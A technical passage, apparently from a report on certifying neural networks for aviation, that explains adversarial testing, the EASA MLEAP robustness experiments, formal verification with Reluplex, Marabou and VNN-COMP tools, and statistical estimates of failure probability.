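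Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. If a network's scores become extremely large, the most common loss function rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and its gradients vanish, although the network's decisions are no more stable than before. Random processing of the image can also mask gradients, because the gradient then points in a different direction each time it is calculated.

A reviewer should be suspicious if a single-step attack finds more failures than a many-step attack, or if random noise causes errors that the gradient attack missed. Accuracy should also collapse at very large ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a network that still scores well must be causing the attack's search to fail.

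Attackers can get around this problem by calculating gradients as if the rounding step were absent, averaging them over many random versions of the image, or building an attack on a similar network and trying the resulting images on the real one. Researchers broke many published defences with such methods, then assembled standard suites of attacks to make weak evaluations less common. The most widely used, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that stays informative when the scores are very large. A third looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth changes square patches at random and needs only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

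AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, so a network may resist all of them but fail against an attack designed for its particular weaknesses. A convincing test would add such an attack, preferably designed by someone who has the network's weights but did not build it.

### Benchmark standings

The public ranking RobustBench orders classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the attack may change each pixel by up to 4/255, about 1.6% of its range. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drew on the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven of them were the large networks ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, their smaller variants, and three models built on the large ones, so the 24 models included fewer than 24 independent designs. Swin-L classifies about 79% of unmodified images correctly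 and about 60% under attack, so even one of the leading networks fails on roughly a quarter of the images it would otherwise get right.

The benchmark *PRBench* (2025) compares training methods by probabilistic robustness, a measure of how often random perturbations cause errors. This is closer to the problem of sensor noise. Another benchmark, *VanillaBench* (2026), examines how much accuracy networks lose on ordinary images when developers train them to resist attacks.

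A high benchmark rank is not evidence that a network is robust within an aircraft's ODD. EASA's MLEAP report states that benchmarks are usually not enough to decide whether a system meets a robustness goal, and notes that label errors average about 6% even in ImageNet. An applicant can still use a benchmark to check its own testing tools. If a ranked model's accuracy under the applicant's attack is clearly higher than the published figure, the attack is too weak to provide much evidence about the applicant's network.

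### Estimating how fast the output can change

EASA's stability formula limits how far the output may move when the input moves by less than δ. A natural way to test it is to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change near an input:

L̂(x) = max over sampled x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

If the true Lipschitz constant within distance δ is L, the output changes by less than L·δ, so the network meets the limit ε whenever L·δ ≤ ε. For a classifier, the same reasoning applies to the margin between the highest class score and the second highest. If the margin is m and shrinks by at most L per unit of perturbation, the decision holds for every perturbation shorter than m/L.

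The estimated safe distance tends to be too large, because random samples in 4,096 dimensions seldom point in the steepest direction. Suppose a sign leads by 0.30 and the steepest sampled rate is 0.15 per unit of L2 distance. The estimated safe distance is then 2.0, well above the 1.28 of typical sensor noise in the taxiway example. But if the samples missed a direction with a rate of 0.30, the calculation guarantees only 1.0. Some methods try to correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They record the steepest rate in each of many batches of samples, fit a distribution to these maxima and use it to estimate the highest possible rate. The result is still an estimate, and its quality depends on how well the distribution fits.

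ISO treats this method as a separability metric, which estimates the smallest perturbation needed to change a decision, and restricts such metrics to comparing models. The same restriction applies to curvature measures, which assume that realistic inputs lie on a smooth surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. The network maps this surface to another, and the less the second surface bends, the more robust the network should be. No particular amount of bending corresponds to an unsafe sign reading, so there is no obvious place to set a limit.

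| Metric | Can it support an absolute pass or fail? |
|---|---|
| Performance drop | Yes, if the drop is below a threshold fixed in advance |
| Flip rate, or another share of failed tests | Yes, by the same rule |
| Corruption error | Yes for separate types and severities, but not after division by a reference network's errors |
| Accuracy under attack | Yes, but only for the stated attack and perturbation size |
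| Smallest perturbation found | It can establish a failure, but not a pass |
| Estimated Lipschitz constant | No, only a comparison of models |
| Curvature | No, only a comparison of models |

ISO states the rules for performance drop, failure rate, separability and curvature. It lists adversarial testing as an example of measuring a performance drop, so the threshold rule also covers adversarial testing. The entries for corruption error and smallest perturbation follow from how those metrics work. Metrics that are only suitable for comparison can still help a developer choose between candidate networks before the formal assessment.

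### The MLEAP project and its visual inspection tests

The MLEAP project tried several of these methods on aviation systems. Its consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, which sells the verification tool Saimple. Numalis led the work on robustness, used Saimple for many of the experiments and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so the project and the ISO draft are not independent. EASA published the report, but the opinions in it are the consortium's.

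One system uses YOLOv5, a common object detector, to find dents in photographs of an aircraft's skin. This version has more than 21 million parameters. The network draws a box around each suspected dent, and the box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Average precision combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of dents that the network finds. On 522 test images, average precision was 54.5% for dents photographed in ambient light and 69.3% for dents lit by an LED bar, both far below the project's target of 95%.

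To test robustness, the team applied Gaussian blur, vertical and horizontal motion blur, Gaussian noise and extra brightness to the same 522 images. Each perturbation had a scale from 0 to 9.

| Perturbation | Ambient-light dents | LED-lit dents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Performance failed at most intensities | Sharp fall, then steady at about 30% |
| Motion blur | Performance failed | Performance failed slightly later |
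| Gaussian noise | Performance failed | Some resistance, then failure |
| Brightness | Performance failed | Performance failed |

The consortium concluded that the network was less robust for one class than for the other and recommended more training data or artificial variations of the existing images. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference. The results are weaker evidence of whether the system could cope with real inspections, because the intensities were round numbers and not measurements from a camera. One step on the motion-blur scale is 10 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the noise scale is a standard deviation of 10%, five times the noise in the taxiway example. The team also judged the curves without stating how large a drop was acceptable, so the tests could not produce a pass or a fail.

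For stability, the team used Saimple to analyse 48 randomly chosen images. The network had drawn 105 boxes on them, 61 of which had the correct class. When pixels in and around a box could vary by one brightness level, all the boxes kept their classification, including the 44 wrong ones, so a flip rate of zero does not show that a network is accurate. Boxes in which the network had little confidence that there was an object were much more sensitive, with a range of possible outputs about 100 times as wide as for the others. For larger perturbations, the tool's approximations became too coarse to give a useful answer.

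The two sets of results also come from different networks. The robustness tests used the original detector, but for the stability analysis the team replaced one of its mathematical functions to reduce computing time. On a smaller test set, this change raised average precision from 52.1% to 80.1% for dents in ambient light and lowered it from 66.9% to 14.6% for dents lit by LEDs. An applicant could not combine such results into a case for one product, because each network would need both kinds of evidence.

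### Air traffic speech recognition

The second system turns radio messages between controllers and pilots into text. The usual score is the word error rate:

WER = (substituted + missing + inserted words) / (words actually spoken)

A perfect transcript scores 0, and a score of 1 means as many errors as spoken words. The team compared two recognisers, Wav2Vec and one built with the Kaldi toolkit, on 3,595 recordings. It simulated faster speech by shortening each recording in steps of 5%, up to 45%. Both recognisers worked relatively well until the recordings were 25% shorter, equivalent to speaking a third faster. Beyond that, Kaldi deteriorated more quickly.

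Accents were a bigger problem. On a sample of 200 recordings from a public collection of air traffic speech, Kaldi had average word error rates of 0.91 for German accents, 0.88 for Swiss German and 0.90 for Swiss French, with no change of speed. The team then combined accents with faster speech to create corner cases. The error rate for German accents stayed fairly steady up to the fourth step and later rose to 0.97. For Swiss German it levelled off at 0.96, and for Swiss French it rose from the first step and reached 1.

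These numbers show a flaw in using the performance drop as a metric. Going by the averages, the recogniser's performance on German-accented speech dropped by only about six points, so it would pass a test that allowed a drop of ten. The drop was small because the recogniser was already getting nearly every word wrong. A test that limits the drop therefore also needs a limit on the score under perturbation.

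In slides for a July 2024 stakeholder day, published by EASA (2024), the consortium called speech rate alone insufficient for assessing robustness. Accents are harder to test, because software cannot simply generate them from existing recordings in the way it can speed up a voice. The applicant has to record new speakers or use outside databases, which may be biased. The slides also describe a small experiment with pictures of clothing, which suggests that a good result for one perturbation is weak evidence about another. Training a classifier on slightly rotated copies made it more stable under small rotations but did little for its robustness to noise.

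The stability analysis of Wav2Vec was more of a feasibility study. The consortium knew of no earlier use of formal methods on such a system. The team added small disturbances to a recording and checked whether individual words, such as "thank" and "you", stayed in the transcript. They did at every level tested, but the hardware could not handle disturbances large enough to find where a word would change. The team also mapped which parts of a recording influenced each word. In one case, the recogniser turned "I report when ready" into "and report when ready", and the wrong first word depended on a larger part of the recording than the team expected. Such maps might one day help to find errors, but the consortium considered them too new to interpret properly.

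### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only a few inputs, each with a known range. The consortium therefore used a tool called Nnenum to check ten safety properties instead of sampling perturbations. Each property requires or forbids certain advice for a range of inputs. The tool either proves a property or returns an input that violates it.

| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| Proven for all the networks concerned | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 |
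| Violated | 2 (35 counterexamples), 7 and 8 |

A counterexample shows that a property is false, but Nnenum does not map the whole unsafe area. Engineers would need such a map to decide where another part of the system should take over from the network.

The consortium considered separate robustness tests unnecessary for ACAS Xu, arguing that a proof covering the entire ODD also covers the edge and corner cases. That reasoning works for properties that the tool has proven, but three of the ten failed. The consortium also considered the stability objective almost automatically met because the networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their response consists of many flat pieces joined at the edges. This argument is less convincing because a flat piece can be very steep, and the advice still switches abruptly between left and right.

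## Proving that outputs hold within a bounded region

When an attack fails, a harmful input may still exist that the search missed. Formal verification can rule this out within a region of inputs that the applicant specifies. The verifier is a program that uses the network's weights to calculate with all the inputs in the region at once. It either proves that the output is acceptable for all of them or looks for one where it isn't. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests, but it can take hours and covers only the specified region.

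### Local robustness, certified radius and certified accuracy

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, up to a radius r, if

argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Verifiers usually work with the margin m(x′), which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The decision holds wherever the margin is positive, so it is enough to show that

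min m(x′) > 0 over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The applicant can also specify any other set as the region, such as a range of brightness changes. For networks that estimate quantities, *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) requires every output to stay between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) while the inputs vary by 5%.

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance r for which a particular method proves that the network's decision stays the same for every input within r. It depends on the method as well as the network. It is a lower bound on the true distance to the nearest input with a different decision, and the smallest decision-changing perturbation found by an attack gives an upper bound.

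Certified accuracy applies this to a whole test set:

CA(r) = (inputs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r) / (all inputs tested)

Certified accuracy supplies the lower limit on true accuracy under the worst perturbation of size r, which accuracy under attack cannot.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or stop without deciding. A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it would decide every case given unlimited time and memory.

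In practice, complete methods also leave some cases undecided because they run out of time. An undecided input can't count towards certified accuracy, but it isn't a known failure either, so an applicant should report the numbers of verified, falsified and undecided inputs separately. Published results can be confusing because many verifiers search for a violation. "Unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) is therefore the good result, meaning that no violation exists, and "satisfiable" (SAT) means that the verifier found a counterexample.

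### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers were designed for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

m = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.8

At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 1.0 and the margin m is 0.2. How far can both inputs change before the margin reaches zero?

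The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. x₁ lies between 0.6 − r and 0.6 + r, and x₂ between 0.4 − r and 0.4 + r.
2. x₁ − x₂ is therefore at least 0.2 − 2r, and x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + 2r.
3. If r is below 0.1, both sums stay positive and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. So h₁ ≥ 0.2 − 2r and h₂ ≤ 1 + 2r.
4. The margin is at least 2(0.2 − 2r) − (1 + 2r) + 0.8 = 0.2 − 6r.

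This is positive as long as r is below 0.2/6, or about 0.033.

For an exact answer, substitute the sums for the ReLUs before looking for the minimum. The margin becomes

m = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.8 = x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.8

The margin is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 − r and x₂ = 0.4 + r, where it equals 0.2 − 4r. The true radius is therefore 0.05, and the margin is zero at (0.55, 0.45).

The gap arises because the interval calculation uses two values of x₁ at once. The minimum of h₁ requires x₁ = 0.6 − r, while the maximum of h₂ requires x₁ = 0.6 + r. No input has both values, and combining them lowers the computed margin by 2r. The interval bounds are still sound, because they include every combination that can occur, along with some that can't.

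| Radius | Interval bounds | Exact analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Proved, margin at least 0.02 | Proved, smallest margin 0.08 |
| 0.04 | Undecided, bound −0.04 | Proved, smallest margin 0.04 |
| 0.06 | Undecided, bound −0.16 | Refuted at (0.54, 0.46), margin −0.04 |

### Exact solving

The exact calculation was easy because both ReLUs stayed positive throughout the region. It becomes harder if we raise the constant from 0.8 to 1.3 and the radius to 0.2. Now x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so h₁ is zero in one part of the region and positive in the rest. Interval bounds show only that the margin is at least −0.1, which doesn't establish whether it stays positive throughout the region.

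Mixed-integer programming handles each uncertain ReLU with a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If h = ReLU(z) and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1 they force h to equal z, and with a = 0 they force h to be zero. Everything else in the network is linear, so a standard solver can look for the smallest margin over both settings of a. In the example, the smallest margin is 0.1 for each setting, at the input (0.6, 0.6), so the decision is proved.

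Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treats the same problem as a search for a contradiction. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, adapted it to ReLU networks as follows:

1. Write the network as linear equations, with two variables for each ReLU, one for the value that enters it and one for the value that leaves it.
2. Add the limits of the region and the condition that the property fails, such as m ≤ 0.
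3. Solve the linear part with the simplex method, and ignore for the moment whether the two variables of each ReLU match.
4. Repair the pairs that don't match. If the same pair has needed five repairs, treat "the input is negative" and "the input is positive" as separate cases.
5. If all pairs match, the solution is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

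A ReLU is uncertain if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. With n uncertain ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases to check, which for 300 ReLUs is about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs into positive and negative cases, tighter bounds on the remaining ones often determined which case applied to each.

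### Bound propagation and abstract interpretation

A verifier can avoid these cases if it accepts bounds that are a little too cautious. Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values at each layer with a simpler shape that encloses it. An interval for each neuron is the simplest such shape. Another is the zonotope, which also records how the values depend on the original inputs. For the first version of the example network, write x₁ = 0.6 + r·e₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + r·e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. Then

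m = 2(0.2 + r·e₁ − r·e₂) − (1 + r·e₁ + r·e₂) + 0.8 = 0.2 + r·e₁ − 3r·e₂

The effects of x₁ on the two ReLUs now partly cancel, and the minimum is 0.2 − 4r, the exact result.

Linear bound propagation gets a similar benefit by working backwards from the margin. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with straight lines that lie below and above it:

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. In the harder version of the example, slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.1, the same useless bound as intervals. With s = 0.5, x₁ drops out of the formula, the margin is at least 1.3 − 2x₂, and the bound is 0.1, which happens to equal the true minimum. In a deep network, the errors of many such lines add up, and the bound may be far below the true minimum.

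### Branch and bound

If a bound is too loose, the verifier can cut the region into pieces and bound each one. In the first version of the example, interval bounds give −0.01 at a radius of 0.035, which fails to prove the decision. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0.6 produces two halves with bounds of 0.025 and 0.06. Both bounds are positive, so the decision holds for the whole region. The same cut works for any radius below 0.04. Four pieces raise this limit to 0.044 and ten raise it to 0.048, approaching the true value of 0.05.

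Branch and bound automates this. The verifier discards every piece that has a positive bound, looks for counterexamples in the others and splits them further until no pieces are left. Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few. For images, verifiers usually split on uncertain ReLUs instead, treating "zero" and "positive" as separate branches. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools now combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also optimises the slopes s and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

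### Guaranteed Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be too low, but a guaranteed upper limit can be calculated from the weights because a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. In the example, a change of r in each input changes each sum by at most 2r and the margin by at most 2·2r + 2r = 6r. Dividing the margin of 0.2 by 6 gives a certified radius of 0.033, the same as with intervals.

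The calculation takes almost no time, and the limit of 6 holds for every possible input, not just those near (0.6, 0.4). But the layers' limits are multiplied together, so ten layers that can each double a change give an overall limit of 1,024. If the actual slope near an image is about 1, the certified radius is about a thousandth of what it could be. Developers can keep the layers' limits small during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

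### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu was the first realistic aviation system on which researchers tried such methods. Its table of advice takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but the 45 networks that replace it, with 300 ReLUs each, take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues first tested general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The best of these solvers solved three of the problems, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

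The safety properties were much harder:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
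| 5, 6, 9 and 10: The advice is consistent within a given region | Proved, one network each | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7: With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Undecided | None given |
| 8: With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted | 11 hours |

A refuted property doesn't always mean the network is at fault. The researchers judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement with the original table, and they planned to remove that disagreement by retraining. No counterexample to property 7 had been found in 2017, which an applicant could easily have taken for a good sign, but the MLEAP consortium later found with Nnenum that this property is false too.

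Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network, with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. For one input, Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025, so the largest robust radius lies between the two. For another, it proved robustness at every radius tested, but the time needed rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to four hours at 0.1. They expected robustness to differ between inputs and concluded that acceptable thresholds would have to be set for each input individually.

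### The Airbus runway-object classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used a later verifier, Marabou, to check a prototype Airbus network that sorts camera images from a taxiing aircraft into "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" and "negative" (no object). The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels. It correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%), and the team checked its robustness on those 1,145.

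The first of the three perturbations, noise, could change each pixel independently by up to ε. Brightness added the same amount b to every pixel. Contrast scaled the pixel values around a fixed mean by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Brightness and contrast are each linear in a single number, so the researchers could put an extra layer in front of the network with b or the contrast factor as its input. Marabou then searched one dimension instead of 1,024. This method doesn't directly apply to rotation, which is not linear in the angle.

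A proof for a large perturbation covers all smaller ones, and a counterexample for a small perturbation is also a counterexample for all larger ones. This made about 60% of the runs unnecessary. For noise and brightness, 48 images exceeded the limit of 80 hours per image and are missing from the results.

| Perturbation | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
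| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

For noise of 0.1, Marabou took about 31 minutes on average to find a proof but less than a minute to find a counterexample. The average times for contrast perturbations were all below five minutes.

Elboher and colleagues concluded that the classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They found this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor lighting is harder to predict than camera behaviour. But the comparison is uneven, because the noise test with ε = 0.1 already includes adding 0.1 to every pixel. Any classifier will therefore do at least as badly on noise as on brightness of the same size. The noise test also looks for the worst possible pattern, which a real sensor would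 almost never produce. The 325 counterexamples at ε = 0.05 are real errors, but they don't show how often the classifier would fail on a noisy camera.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP runs the tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 main track had 24, which together contained 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

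| Benchmark | Parameters | Most problems settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu safety properties | 13,000 per network | 186 of 186 |
| Collins Aerospace estimator of remaining component life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, networks with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, without a single proof |
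| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has improved considerably. Three tools in the competition settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the verifier PyRAT needed less than three seconds for nearly all of the first fifty. The tools found 47 violations, partly because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including some that the 2017 study left out.

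The largest network was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. It was tested on only 18 problems, with perturbations ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier could do for an applicant, because difficulty depends at least as much on the size of the perturbation and the number of ReLUs whose state it leaves uncertain. In another benchmark, on camera movement, the tools settled 99 of 100 problems, but the rotations were only around 0.00025°. The taxiway-sign specification allows 3°, about 12,000 times as much.

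The organisers of the two photograph benchmarks with 200 problems removed the images that simple bound propagation could already verify. The remaining images are unusually hard, so the success rates are also not estimates for an ordinary project.

A better guide to what is achievable comes from six networks that their developers had trained specifically to be easy to certify. Results for three of them, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, were as follows:

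| Perturbation (L∞) | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide one, but the wide network may be more robust. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could only narrow the true robust accuracy to between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. Even 8/255, or about 0.03, is only a third of the L∞ radius of 0.094 that would cover the sensor noise in the taxiway example, and at 8/255 the network gets more than 40% of unmodified images wrong.

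An applicant also has to trust the verifier. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, 58 from the 2026 version of Nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind language models, had nearly all the refutable problems removed beforehand. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining problems and α,β-CROWN for 123, but a broken tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200.

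Some verifiers can output proofs that a much simpler program can check, and the competition's organisers want to require this in the long term. Running a second, independent verifier would also help, and this is becoming easier. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it gave no incorrect answers.

### Formal methods as a means of compliance

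Aviation regulators already accept mathematical proof as evidence for conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some tests with formal analysis if they can justify that the method is sound. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal analysis of neural networks in a joint project, ForMuLA, which ended with a report in April 2023. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, so that airlines can plan maintenance on the ground.

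According to EASA, ForMuLA showed that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour under several of EASA's objectives. In slides from the same year, Cofer (2023) called them an "anticipated means of compliance" that EASA had validated for these objectives, a weaker status than general acceptance. The ForMuLA report recommends no specific method or tool, and EASA's summary lists scalability as an open problem.

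The bearing example was also fairly favourable. The related Collins benchmark in VNN-COMP has 400 to 800 inputs, but its robustness problems vary only 2 to 16 of them, by 5% to 40%. It also includes monotonicity (for example, that a certain change in the sensor data never raises the estimated life) and required output ranges for given inputs. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17. An applicant with a network of this size can reasonably plan to use formal verification for LM-12 and LM-13.

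ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. The applicant states the property and the set of inputs, then chooses a technique that suits the type of network. The standard doesn't set a minimum radius or certified accuracy, so the applicant still has to justify these from the operational design domain (ODD). A proof also applies only to the network that the verifier analysed, and the onboard version may round numbers differently.

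### From single inputs to the whole domain

EASA's remark that formal methods appear limited to local evaluations is fair for networks that process images. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, make the same point from the applicant's side in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023). They argue that global robustness would be desirable in a certifiable system, but they saw obstacles in the size of vision networks and in requirements, such as good performance in any weather, that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

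Katz and colleagues did define global robustness in a form that a solver can use. It takes two copies of the network with separate inputs x₁ and x₂, and requires for every output i that

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ ⇒ |fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)| ≤ ε

for all possible x₁ and x₂. This is essentially EASA's stability formula, applied to the scores everywhere at once. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region, so in 2017 the team succeeded only on small networks. A guaranteed Lipschitz bound proves the same statement with ε = L·δ, but for deep networks L is usually too large to be useful.

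Until 2026, the competition's problem format could not express properties that involve two copies of a network. An ACAS Xu benchmark on monotonicity is among the first to use the updated format, and four tools refuted all 50 of its properties. This is encouraging for finding faults, but finding a counterexample is much easier than proving that a property holds globally.

If a network has few inputs, the verifier can cover the domain piece by piece. Dividing the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten gives 100,000 boxes, and branch and bound needs far fewer because it only splits boxes where the bounds are loose. This is why the MLEAP consortium could refer to proofs over the entire ODD. Another benchmark asks whether a controller keeps a system safe from every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 problems, half of them with proofs. EASA's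 remark is too pessimistic for systems like these. But for a 4,096-pixel image of a taxiway sign, even dividing each pixel's range in two would give about 10¹²³³ boxes.

One way around this is to put a second network in front of the controller to generate the images. In a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing system, the generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that change the appearance of the scene. The controller then steers by that image. Nine tools settled all 60 problems and found that 59 of the properties hold. Eight of the tools supplied proofs, while SobolBox relies on sampling. Each proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the stated input ranges. The applicant still has to show that real cameras don't produce anything significantly different, and there is no proof of that.

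The applicant can also combine local proofs with statistics. If a verifier certifies the required radius for every one of 2,000 images drawn at random from the ODD, the applicant can be 95% confident that at least 99.85% of such images are robust within that radius. Each proof covers all perturbations within its region, but the claim about the rest of the ODD relies on sampling. Large networks may also need sampling to certify each image, as in randomised smoothing, which certifies a radius with a small, stated chance of error.

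## Estimating the probability of failure under perturbation

A single bad input refutes a robustness property, even if no camera would record that input. For random disturbances such as sensor noise, an applicant may care more about how often the network fails. The estimated failure probability depends on the noise distribution the applicant assumes. Showing that failures are very rare takes either billions of trials or a special sampling method.

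### Failure probability and the worst case

The failure probability of a classifier at an input x is

p = Pr[m(x′) ≤ 0], with x′ drawn at random from a distribution π

where m is the margin between the original class and its closest rival, and π describes the perturbed versions of x. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced this measure for neural networks. It works for any property that a program can check one input at a time, such as a limit on the error in a runway's position.

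A network can have a tiny failure probability and still fail very close to x. In the simplified network used earlier to explain attacks, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 typically moves the correct sign's lead by only 0.013. A lead of 0.30 is more than 23 times as large, so the failure probability is about 10⁻¹²¹. But an attacker who chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel can reverse the decision by changing every pixel by 0.0074, about a third of the noise's standard deviation.

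Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be unsuitable when an effective adversary chooses the input, because the distance to the nearest failure then matters more. An applicant could reasonably use failure probabilities for sensor noise under LM-12 and a worst-case method for adversarial inputs under LM-13. *PRBench* compared 229 trained models and found that training against attacks usually improved robustness to both random perturbations and attacks, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Training aimed at random perturbations kept accuracy higher but gave less protection against attacks.

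*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure for networks that estimate a quantity. The measure suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the mean squared error when noise is added to the inputs. The mean can be small even if a few errors are large, so a safety case would probably also need the probability that the error exceeds a stated size.

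### How many trials a claim needs

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures and claims that the failure probability is below p accepts a risk d of being wrong. The number of trials must therefore satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ d, which gives

n = ln(d) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 99% confidence |
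|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below p takes roughly 3/p independent trials with no failures, so a limit of one in a billion requires about 3 billion trials. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run 5 million trials on a network with some 2 million parameters. At that speed, 3 billion trials would take 25 days for a single starting image. Collecting 3 billion real frames at 10 per second would take more than nine years of continuous filming.

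If some trials fail, the tester needs a confidence bound. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value p_U at which k or fewer failures in n trials would have probability d:

Σ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = d, summed over i from 0 to k

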